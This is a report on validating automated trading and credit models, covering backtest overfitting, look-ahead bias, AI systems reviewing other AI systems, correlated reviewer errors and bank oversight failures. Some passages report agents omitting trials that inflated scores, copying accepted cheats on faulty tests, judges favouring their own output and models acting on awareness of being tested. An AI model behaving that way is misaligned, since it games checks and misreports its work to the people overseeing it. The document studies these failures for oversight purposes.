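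Of the 75 papers, 51 percent deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered only 12 months. Seven papers adjusted a result for the number of trials. Another 23 reported a count of trials, but 13 of those counted repeated runs of a single strategy, which does not show how many strategies the researchers tried. Only 5 papers deducted costs, protected against the model having seen the test period, and reported a count of any kind.

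Zhang reports that three of the five predictions failed, including one that fewer than 10 percent of papers would disclose a trial count or an adjusted result. Reporting these failures makes the audit more credible, as does the fact that a second round of coding agreed with the first on 89 percent of the answers about trials. But the second round covered only 18 papers, Zhang assembled the collection of papers, and Zhang sells research tools in this field.

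*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found that a similar share of trading systems reported explicit costs: 47 of 80, or 59 percent, compared with 49 percent in Zhang's audit. It also found that 50 of the 80 kept their training and test periods in chronological order. This is a weaker precaution than testing on data from after the language model's training ended, because the model may have read about the test period during training.

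All four studies, two by Gençay and two by Zhang, indicate that a good backtest from an automated search is poor evidence by itself. The studies are not fully independent, because they come from only two researchers and Gençay's two use the same software and much of the same data. But Zhang used a separate system, different markets and a different safeguard, and saw the same collapse. The audit shows only that most of the papers don't give readers enough information to tell whether the published strategies work.

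### Good strategies that strict tests reject

A correction can also be too strict. Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, used software to build 136,000 strategies from accounting ratios, past returns and the letters in companies' ticker symbols. For each year from 1983 to 2020, they chose the top 1 percent using only earlier data. Those strategies returned an average of 5.7 percent a year, almost the same as the 5.9 percent from strategies in academic journals. A correction that other researchers had recommended would have rejected nearly all 136,000, although thousands went on to produce notable returns.

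Chen and Dim used empirical Bayes, a method that uses the spread of all the scores to estimate how much of each one is luck. Suppose the strategies' Sharpe ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.4. Luck then accounts for 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 64 percent, of the variance. In the simplest form of the method, the best estimate for a strategy that scored 1.5 is the remaining 36 percent of its score, or 0.54.

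This reduces every score but barely changes their order. Choosing the strategies with the highest past Sharpe ratios did about as well as the full method, with an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.45 compared with 1.46. So selection luck may harm a firm's performance forecasts more than its choice of strategies. Chen and Dim held more than a thousand strategies at once, which averages out much of the luck, whereas each of Gençay's searches reported a single winner, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

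Most of the profits also came before about 2005. The top 1 percent earned 8.2 percent a year until then and 2.0 percent afterwards. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) found much the same for published strategies. Among the larger stocks that make up 90 percent of the market's value, the median strategy has earned about 1 percent a year since 2005, before costs. According to the paper, the original discoveries were real, but investors have since traded most of the profit away. Correcting for the number of trials cannot predict this decline, so a strategy that passes every test still needs monitoring.

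### What a validator should demand

Validators need the complete log of trials, including the failures, rather than a summary. *VST* could not finish its own correction because it had stored only each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, and the formula needs the returns. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had to estimate the spread from seven variants, the only ones its software could rerun, although the researchers had tried others. The log should also record the backtesting software and its version, since *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that one strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs.

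The log has to cover every search on the same data, or someone could still buy a certificate for $70. The agent should have no way to run a backtest outside the logged system, as in Gençay's design. Counting every trial can set a high bar for a strategy. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data. With those numbers, the best trial would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, by luck alone, and none of the paper's strategies came close.

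Validators also need data that the search has never used, and they should control access to it. *AQuA* (2026) presents a trading research agent that improves its own methods. The paper scores the system on the final test period only once, after freezing it, and never gives the agent the result. If the agent could use that result to try again, the test period would become part of the search.

Lenders have an advantage because a bank can hold back tens of thousands of loans for testing, which leaves much less room for luck than a few years of returns on one strategy. But loans from the same years share the same economy, so the best of 5,000 scorecards may still be the one that happened to suit a boom. Continual validation addresses the shortage of fresh data by simulating new data for each update, but nobody can simulate an unseen decade of market history with much confidence.

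Finally, the developer has to fix the stopping rule before the search begins. In three of Gençay's searches, a strategy beat the bar when first tested but failed against the final bar after about 100 trials. A developer free to stop at any winner would have reported all three. The rule can still allow early stopping, which can avoid most of the trials.

### When trials are missing or the model remembers the answers

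Agents sometimes leave trials out of their reports. In Epoch AI's experiment, one agent never mentioned the reruns that had inflated its score. If a trading agent runs 1,000 backtests but logs only 100, the Sharpe ratio threshold from the earlier table is 1.3 instead of 1.6, so a strategy that reached 1.5 by luck passes.

A validator who doubts the reported number of trials, N, can assume a much larger one, which is a workable precaution because the threshold rises so slowly with N. An error in the spread of scores is harder to correct. If the agent logs only its better attempts, their scores will be close together, and a spread half as wide as the true one halves the threshold. No assumption about N makes up for that. *QuantCortex* (2026) has an incomplete history of trials and rightly limits its conclusions to the strategies it studied.

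No log can include every trial that influenced a strategy. Gençay's agent received hints such as momentum and low volatility, which became well known because researchers had tested them for decades, often on overlapping data. The agent's count of 102 trials excludes that earlier work, and nobody knows how many trials to add for it.

Deflation corrects for luck but not for memory. In the August study, Gençay planted a strategy that could see the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 in the search period and 51 in the test period, and its DSR was a perfect 1.00 because its performance did not depend on luck.

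Gençay's software did not offer the agent such data, but it could not remove what a language model had learned in training. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias: a model trained in 2024 may have learned which shares rose in 2019. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites findings that models can recall exact market values from before their training cutoff but none from after it. It also reports that in *Profit Mirage* (2025) the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51 to 62 percent after the cutoff. Changes in the market may explain part of that fall, and the survey notes that the size of the bias depends on the task.

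This affects Gençay's own studies, because both models came out after most of the 2022 to 2025 test period had passed. Anything the models had memorized about those years should have helped the strategies, which makes their failure more convincing. But if a strategy had succeeded, a validator could not have told whether the strategy was sound or the model had memorized what happened in the market.

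Some methods can partly correct for memorised outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) estimates how strongly a model has memorised the outcome for a particular company and period, so a validator could give less weight to strongly memorised cases. Li and colleagues reduce the influence of memorised outcomes while the model is answering, without retraining it. Across eleven models, the correlation between rankings before and after the training cutoff rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so some of the distortion remained. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test period, but only one of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit used such a model.

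The cleanest test uses only data from after the language model's training ended, preferably from live trading. A firm can start a new strategy with a small amount of money. A year may be enough if the true Sharpe ratio is 2, but a ratio of 0.6 requires about eleven years, by which time the firm will have replaced the language model many times.

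## Can one AI system effectively challenge another?

Somebody has to read the logs of an automated search, rerun its code and guard the unused data, and people cannot do this for every version. The bank whose software retrains 40 models a week produces 2,080 versions a year, and its ten validators can fully review about 80. Software could read all of them. To count as effective challenge, though, an AI reviewer has to be competent enough to find faults and independent enough not to repeat the builder's mistakes. (It also needs influence, which depends on the power the bank gives its reviewers.)

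### What AI reviewers do well

The best argument for AI review is that it can cover every version of a model. Suppose an agent takes an hour to rerun one version's code, compare its inputs with the documents and test it on every group of applicants. It can then review all 40 versions in 40 hours, well before the next retraining. With reviews this short, instead of six weeks long, the bank could hold each version back until its review ended, so approval would again come before use.

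A bank can also test an AI reviewer more thoroughly than it could test a human reviewer. It can plant 300 faults in old models, count how many the AI reviewer finds, change the reviewer's instructions and repeat the exercise overnight. The reviewer's judgement may vary from run to run, as the cryptocurrency agents' choices did. But a test the reviewer writes as ordinary code can give the same result every time, and the bank can run it on later versions of the model without the reviewer.

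There is some evidence that AI can review work competently. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer read code written by agents that had cheated on a programming test, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) reports that AI-assisted reviews found nine defects in earlier versions of a software package for evaluating validation agents. Those versions had passed all their own automatic checks. One defect was that the comparison program never ran the model it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. However, a person led most of these reviews, so they don't show what the AI would have found alone.

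These were faults in code, which a reviewer can demonstrate by pointing to a line or running a test. Open-ended work is harder. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks from the research group's own work, such as planning research projects, and the leading models averaged 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that plans research poorly may still notice a wrong weight in a scorecard, but it would be a poor sole judge of whether the scorecard's design makes sense.

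### Missing the same fault

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the faults the first one missed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of faults that two reviewers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both miss:

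both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of a model's flaws. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of the flaws get past both reviewers (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 12 percent (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Suppose one in ten of the bank's versions is bad, or 208 a year. A single reviewer would miss about 42 of them. Adding a second reviewer would cut that to 8 if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but only to 25 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

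Researchers have not measured these correlations for AI systems that validate bank models, but they have measured them on general tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

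Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure allows for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91 percent, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most it could be, which is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

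This trend complicates a bank's plan to wait for better models. A better reviewer misses fewer faults, but a larger share of those it does miss may be faults the builder missed too.

### More reviewers, or different ones

Adding reviewers brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula like the one for correlated backtests converts this into a number of independent votes:

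effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these questions are ambiguous, since the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

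At a correlation of 0.39, two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of faults would both miss the same fault about 10 percent of the time. The 12 percent in the earlier example is therefore somewhat pessimistic, but much closer than the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

A bank looking for faults can investigate whenever any reviewer objects, instead of following the majority. Only faults missed by every reviewer then go undetected. This produces more false alarms, but it stops eight mistaken reviewers from outvoting one who correctly objects.

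Correlations between pairs of reviewers can understate how often all of them fail together. If three reviewers are each wrong half the time, and their errors are independent in every pair, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from none to a quarter of cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2.1 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these failures. Still, a bank should measure how often all its reviewers fail together, because it cannot work this out from the pairs.

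Using a different vendor's model as the challenger helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 percent within families to 8.9 percent across them.

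Under the formula, a more accurate second reviewer can help more than a less correlated one. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of faults that both miss from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Replacing one reviewer with one that misses only 10 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 6.3 percent. A bank should therefore choose a second reviewer by counting the planted faults that get past both, rather than by vendor.

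Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank gives both reviewers two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "the default rate is above 3 percent" and "the default rate is 3 percent or lower". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, the check misses the error, because their answers look the same as two correct ones. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in models' written answers. It can reveal a problem with little effort, but it cannot show that two reviewers are reliable.

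### Marking similar work too generously

Shared errors also affect how one model grades another's work, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A reviewer weaker than the builder could therefore reject sound work as well as approve faulty work.

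In Goel and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether the marks fall when a model is made less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

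Hong's November tests found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same AI system builds a scorecard and compares it with a validator's challenger, it might choose its own scorecard even when the challenger is better. The tests cover one organisation's work, so the size of the effect in credit modelling is unknown. A bank can avoid much of the risk by using fixed code to score both models on held-out loans, and by not telling the AI which model it built when asking for its opinion on the design.

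### A crew that builds and a crew that reviews

Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, built an early version of AI review at Discover Financial Services, an American card lender. One crew of eight agents built models. Its members extracted and explored the data, prepared the variables, chose a type of model, trained and tested it, and wrote the documentation, while a "judge" agent assessed their work. A second crew of six agents reviewed the result:

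- A compliance checker compared the documentation with a modelling guide.
- A replication agent rebuilt the model and checked that its results matched.
- A third agent examined conceptual soundness, including which variables mattered most.
- An outcome analyser altered the test data to imitate extreme conditions.
- A writer documented the review, and another judge agent assessed it.

Okpala and colleagues applied the crews to card fraud, card approvals and portfolio credit risk. Their work shows that agents can carry out the steps of a validation in order, with a person assigning tasks and correcting mistakes.

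The separation between the crews was weak, though. The review crew ran on language models that the builders' crew also used, and its judge was a copy of the builders' judge with added instructions about model risk. One person directed both crews. The modelling guide was an illustrative one generated by AI.

Replication also cannot reveal that the developer chose the wrong tests, because it only reruns them. In the fraud data, 99.83 percent of transactions were legitimate, so a useless model that approved everything would be 99.83 percent accurate, and a replication agent would correctly confirm that figure. The builders' crew also calculated recall, the share of frauds a model catches, which would expose such a model, but somebody has to decide that recall matters.

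Ahmadi Achachlouei points out that Okpala and colleagues compared their modelling crew with other ways of building models, but did not compare their review crew with an ordinary automated validation workflow. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the review agents added.

### Crediting an agent only for what it adds

In November 2026 Ahmadi Achachlouei proposed a protocol to measure how effectively one AI system can challenge another. It begins with a fixed workflow, containing no language model, that runs the same required tests on every model and records the results. The bank then adds an agent for one task, keeps everything else the same, and credits the agent only with faults the workflow missed. An agent that explains a known fault well may save people time, but the protocol measures that separately, in hours.

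The test cases are six versions of an invented credit scorecard. Two are sound, and the other four contain five faults in total. The workflow finds three of the faults, including a weight of +0.7 that should be −0.4 under the design. That error raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561 and turns a refusal into an approval. The workflow misses the other two faults. In one, the developer describes the default estimates as acceptable although 45 customers in one group defaulted and the model predicted 20. In the other, a study of a district-based variable lacks the evidence needed to judge how the variable affects different groups.

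Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted policies, which are fixed rules that imitate good and bad reviewers:

| Scripted policy | Cases right | Faults found | Faults the workflow missed | Other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal reviewer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's findings | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
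| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported |
| Accepts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false statements endorsed |

The four poor reviewers have identical scores on the first two measures. The workflow accounts for all of the 60 percent score for finding faults, though that score looks respectable.

When an agent finds a fault that ordinary code could catch, the agent gets a one-time credit and the bank adds a permanent test for that fault before the next round. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test for the group with 45 defaults, the policy that only repeats the workflow rose to 5 out of 6 cases, although the policy itself hadn't changed and still found nothing new. This rule also makes review cheaper over time, because the bank no longer needs an agent to find faults that a few lines of code can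 detect.

The protocol requires an agent to save enough work to justify its cost:

hours to save per review = (fixed cost ÷ number of reviews + extra cost per review) ÷ hourly staff cost

If an agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 plus $100 per review, and staff cost $150 an hour, it must save 34 staff hours per review to break even over 20 reviews, or 14 hours per review over 50. These are the hours saved after subtracting the time people spend checking the agent's work and dealing with its false alarms.

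Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent. The scripted policies show that the scoring can distinguish different kinds of bad reviewer, but not which kind a language model would be. A useful trial would need many cases. At 95 percent confidence, twelve independent cases without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes 299 cases without a failure.

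### Builders that learn from rejected work

Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat it read, but the cheating continued. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Among those who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 percent did the same, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, the record labelled almost every cheat as rejected, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat.

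So the reviewer was competent, but the builders learned the wrong lesson from the way its findings reached them. A bank should keep failed attempts out of the builders' working records but save them for its validators. Using a fresh agent may also help. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. The rate fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

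Warnings helped too, but much less after an automatic check had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied the cheat if it was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if it was labelled as accepted. A reviewer that approves a bad method once may therefore cause more than one error, because other agents may copy the method even after a warning.

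The results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. In most of Vaid's own experiments, he planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. These experiments show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it would start in a bank.

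### When every agent leaves the problem to another

A team can also fail without cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on these patients, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

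Teams chose to catch fewer cases than single agents did. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, and about 1 point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

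Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, so team members were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The language model that classified the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels.

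Neither review nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it.

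For model review, this suggests naming one reviewer who must test the complete model, including how its data, code and cut-off work together. Splitting validation among specialised agents, as Okpala and colleagues did, could leave nobody responsible for checking how the parts work together. Each team in the experiments used a single Claude model, so a team that mixes models might behave differently. The experiments also treat a single agent's choice as the target, although a more cautious program is not always better.

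### Models that help test models

Frontier developers already use models to grade models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. One score covers whether Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge gave 43 percent of transcripts a 6 or higher, which means it found a link to a specific choice or action, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

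The judge can grade far more transcripts than people could read. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. A validator would also ask which model did the judging, and how often it agreed with people who read the same transcripts. If the judge shares blind spots with Mythos 5.2, a good score could hide a fault that neither model recognises.

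A system card may not list every way one model helped make or test another. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, for example, omits Sol's part in training Luna.

Developers also use outside evaluators. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's tests supported the company's view that the model remained well below its human researchers. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without payment and wrote the first summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Such outside review is much more independent than a model grading its successor, though METR still depended on Anthropic for some of its evidence, including answers from a company questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

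### Which duties to delegate

An AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approvals. If it reports a wrong weight in a model, a validator can rerun the calculation and confirm the error in minutes, whatever the reviewer's biases. But an approval could mean either that the model is sound or that the reviewer missed the same error as the system that built it.

The evidence therefore supports giving AI reviewers work whose results can be checked. They can rerun code, compare documents with what the software does, search for groups of applicants on whom a model performs badly, and write new tests. They can also draft findings, as long as a person compares the draft with the evidence. AI reviewers should receive developers' documents as material to examine, never as instructions, because otherwise a sentence in a development report could steer the review.

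People should decide what a model is for, which errors matter most, what counts as a pass, and whether to close a finding, because otherwise the only check on these decisions would be another model's opinion. An AI reviewer may also sort the queue of alarms. But if it can dismiss an alarm without a person checking it, a blind spot it shares with the model under review could lead it to dismiss the cases people most need to see.

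Someone also has to look for faults among the versions that every AI reviewer approved, and random sampling is a slow way to find them. If two AI reviewers approve all 1,872 of the bank's good versions and 25 of its 208 bad ones, only about 1.3 percent of the approved versions are bad. A random sample of 40 approved versions for full review would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one bad version. Planting known faults gives much more information for the same effort, especially if validators base them on past failures that AI reviewers missed.

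## Do reviewers have the independence and power to stop a model?

Finding a fault does not stop a model. The reviewer also has to press the objection when colleagues would rather not hear it, and somebody with authority has to act. The chance that review stops a bad model is therefore a product:

chance of stopping it = chance of finding the fault × chance of then pressing the objection × chance that the bank then acts

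In an invented example, a reviewer finds 80 percent of serious faults and presses the objection in 70 percent of those cases, and the bank acts on half of the objections. Review then stops 28 percent of bad models. A better reviewer who finds 95 percent of the faults raises that only to 33 percent. If the bank keeps the original reviewer but acts on 90 percent of objections, it stops 50 percent. AI reviewers and automatic tests mostly help find faults. Pressing objections and acting on them depend on people, and banks have a long record of how people did both in the years when people also built the models.

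### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which resemble insurance. One side pays premiums, and the other pays out if a company defaults. The press called the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. His unit, the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits the bank had not lent out, and the portfolio that lost the money was meant partly to offset the bank's lending risk.

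Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, trace the loss to conflicting orders. In December 2011 senior executives told the unit to shrink the portfolio, but they also wanted it to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. The traders tried to do all three by buying protection against defaults at riskier companies and selling protection on safer ones to help pay for it. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

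The bank tracked this risk with value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, such as on one day in 20. For four consecutive days in January 2012, the unit exceeded its own VaR limit and also pushed the bank over its firm-wide limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the firm-wide limit, according to a US Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report. On 30 January the unit began using a new VaR model, and its reported risk immediately fell by about half.

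The bank's Task Force described in January 2013 how that model passed review. The unit had wanted a replacement since 2011 because its staff thought the old model overstated their risk. An employee who had never built a VaR model developed the new one and ran it through a series of spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. JPMorgan's model reviewers noticed that this process was error-prone and asked for only limited backtesting. Meanwhile the unit was over its limit, and its managers pressed for a quick decision. The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result, and thought they may have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculations, which it never did.

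One of the spreadsheets contained a mistake in a formula, which Treasury & Risk (2013) called a very common problem. The developer wanted to measure how much a rate had changed relative to its average level, but the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates:

intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rose from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5 percent, but the formula actually used gives 4.8 percent. The error halves every change, so the market looks half as volatile. The Task Force could not establish how much this lowered the VaR, partly because it did not know whether the mistake affected every instrument.

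The bank went back to the old model in May. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the unit's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 was $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. The bank had reported $60 million under both models for the first quarter of 2011. If the 2011 figure is right, a reviewer who compared the two models on the previous year's portfolio would have seen no difference, since the gap appeared only after the traders had changed what they held.

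### Failed analysis and failed authority

The formula error was a failure of analysis. Recalculating a few changes by hand would have exposed it in minutes, but nobody did so. An AI reviewer that reran the spreadsheets might well have caught it.

The approval was a different kind of failure, because the reviewers already knew enough to refuse. They had seen that people were pasting data between spreadsheets, but they approved the model on a promise that this would be fixed. A more capable reviewer under the same pressure could have written a better report and still approved the model.

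Risk oversight elsewhere in the unit also lacked authority. The Task Force found that the unit's risk committee met infrequently and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The unit's chief risk officer was new and still learning the job as the positions grew. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Given so many breaches, one more warning from a correct VaR model probably would not have been decisive.

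One limit did work, a cap on the loss the portfolio would suffer if the cost of default protection rose by a tenth on every position. The traders broke it on 22 March. Ina Drew, the head of the unit, learned of this the next day. She had the power to order them to stop trading, and she did. By then the portfolio was very large, and the bank needed the rest of the year to get out of it.

The model was therefore only one contributor to the loss. It removed one obstacle to a bad strategy while the traders were also valuing their positions too favourably. However, the Task Force relied heavily on the memories of the traders, including the main architect of the trades, and could not verify all of them. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, doubted that the Task Force was independent at all, noting that its view of Dimon's responsibility closely matched Dimon's own. The Senate subcommittee,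 which had its own documents and interviews, was much harder on the bank's managers, but it also described a faulty model that was approved while the unit was over its limit.

### Approved models that favoured the bank

Larger studies give better evidence about ordinary review than a single scandal does. They have looked at the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Supervisors have to approve these models, so each one has passed both an internal and an external review. The bank still gains from an optimistic model, because it can hold less capital. Under the standard international formula, a bank needs about $92 of capital for every $1,000 of a typical company loan if the yearly chance of default is 2 percent, and about $74 if it is 1 percent. These figures assume that the loan has two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45 percent of it after a default.

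German banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) could compare loans under approved models with loans still under the older fixed rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 150 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, 200 to 250 would actually default. Banks held less capital against the loans made under the models, even though those loans defaulted more often and caused larger losses than loans under the fixed rules.

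Bad timing might explain part of this, because the new system arrived in 2007 and models fitted to calm years were soon used in a financial crisis. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safe, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. In the version they published in 2022, Behn and colleagues also found that the banks with the most to gain from understating their risk understated it the most, which a crisis alone would not explain.

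In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the estimates that American banks sharing a large loan each made of the borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than their partners. Across a whole portfolio, the difference could reach about one percentage point. The low-capital banks' estimates were also a poorer guide to the interest they charged, which suggests they may have priced loans using a different view of the risk from the one they reported to regulators.

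Incentives explain the findings of both studies better than a lack of skill does, though neither study shows that anyone meant to deceive. A team can try several defensible models and keep the one that managers like, and software can do the same much faster. Suppose software fits 40 models whose estimates of the default rate are centered on the true rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of that rate. If the models' errors are independent and the software submits the model that requires the least capital, the submitted estimate will be about 22 percent too low on average. Each of the 40 models might still pass validation. The bank can avoid this bias by selecting a model without considering how much capital it requires.

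Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks as part of its targeted review of internal models already in use. The investigators recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, or about 29 per investigation. The central bank let the banks keep using internal models but required corrections, and its decisions raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent. At the basic requirement of 8 percent, the banks needed roughly €22 billion more capital.

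Some of that 12 percent increase came from the central bank replacing national supervisors' several interpretations of the rules with one, so the figure does not measure bias alone. Still, many of these shortcomings had remained after the banks' own validation. The outside reviewers made a difference because they could enter the bank, examine the model and order a change.

Behn and colleagues went further and argued for simpler, more transparent rules instead of ever more complicated models. Such rules would give banks less to manipulate, but they also treat safe and risky borrowers alike, which can push a bank towards the risky ones because they pay higher interest. Regulators have since set a floor under the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models, which keeps some of the benefit of each approach.

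### The models that nobody sees

All of this evidence concerns models that reviewers approved. Nobody has a comparable count of the bad models they stopped, and without one, the quality of approved models is a poor measure of how well reviewers do their job.

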